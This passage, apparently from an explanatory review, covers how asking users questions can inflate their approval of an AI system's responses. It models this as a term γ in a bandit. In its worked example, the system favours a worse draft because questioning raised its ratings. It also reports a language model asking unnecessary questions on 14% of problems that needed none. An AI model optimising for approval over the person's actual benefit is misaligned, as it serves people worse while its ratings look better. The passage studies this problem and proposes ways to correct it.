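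The design can't separate the effect of asking from the effect of this better fit. Requests for changes based on taste fell from 19% of responses to 11%, so fit probably explains some of the higher acceptance. Better fit is a good reason to accept a correct response, but it doesn't fix an error such as a lock arriving late. To isolate the effect of asking, a future study could collect everyone's preferences a week earlier and give both groups equally well-fitted responses, with only one group answering questions just before seeing them.

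Li, Tamkin and colleagues had looked for a change in people's judgements after questioning and found none. But they compared how often each group said yes to the same test cases, so changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out. Their participants also didn't check a response that used their own answers, and Zheng and colleagues found the effect when people did this.

### What higher approval does to a bandit

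The linear model has no term for the questions that come before a response. If asking raises later approval, a more accurate model of the reaction would be

r = x·θ* + γa + noise,

where a is 1 if the system has just asked about something the response reflects, and 0 otherwise. The number γ is the extra approval due to asking. An algorithm that leaves it out will attribute the extra approval to the response's features.

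Suppose the pool holds only drafts A and C, worth 0.8 and 0.6 to the person in the running example, and γ is 0.3. The system always asks about humour before it shows C, and the person reacts with 0.9. It shows A without a question, and the person reacts with 0.8. The system settles on C because C gets higher ratings, although C is worth 0.2 less to the person each time.

An effect of this size is plausible. In a logistic model, the rise in acceptance of flawed responses from 39% to 52% corresponds to an increase in value of 0.53, more than twice the difference between B and A. Some of that increase may come from better fit, which is a real benefit and so should not be counted in γ.

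The effect would also distort comparisons between algorithms. In a live test that used average ratings, an algorithm that asks questions would gain γ even if it chose no better drafts. This wouldn't show up in the simulations because the simulated users' reactions to a response didn't depend on earlier questions.

A developer could estimate γ by skipping some questions at random and comparing reactions to similar responses with and without them. The system would then leave γ out when it ranks the responses. Asking the person to compare two responses cancels γ only if both reflect the attribute equally, so it doesn't help when the system has just asked about humour and one response is funny and the other serious.

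### When should a model ask?

If questions can reduce scrutiny, the system has another reason to avoid unnecessary ones. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, give a rule for deciding whether a question is needed:

- Act if at least one option is acceptable under every preference the person might have.
- Ask if every possible preference can be satisfied, but no single option satisfies them all.
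- Propose relaxing a requirement if no option meets the requirements.

After the error-free ranking B, A, C, D, the system should send B without asking a question. Under the rule, it should ask one once draft E is added. If the person wants a ten-word note that tells two anecdotes, learning more about their taste won't help, so the model should suggest dropping a requirement.

This is close to the cone test for identifying the best response, but a language model has to apply it without being given a confidence region. Li, Lin and colleagues tested this on 4,320 problems about choosing apartments, scheduling meetings, allocating objects and matching people. Half of the problems needed no question or change of requirements, so the model should simply have acted. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made the right decision 92.6% of the time overall. It got 14% of the problems in that half wrong (303 errors),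 compared with less than 1% of the rest (18 errors).

On a separate set of paired problems, where only one problem in each pair needed a question or a change, GPT-6 Astra got both problems right in 76.7% of pairs. That rose to 98.3% when the researchers' instructions specified what each kind of answer had to contain. The study had no human users, so it doesn't show how much the unnecessary questions would have bothered people.

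Models can also answer questions about preferences without enough information. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave four models a person's ranking of single items and asked which of two sets that person would prefer. When the ranking didn't determine the answer, the models almost always chose the set with the top-ranked item, even when that set held one item and the other held 20. Their answers usually didn't mention that this was an assumption. Offering "not enough information" as an answer helped on some tasks, but it also led one model to choose that answer when the information was sufficient.

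The rule from *Ask, Relax, or Act?* doesn't account for how much a wrong choice would lose. It requires a question about B and E, even though sending B without asking would lose at most 0.05.
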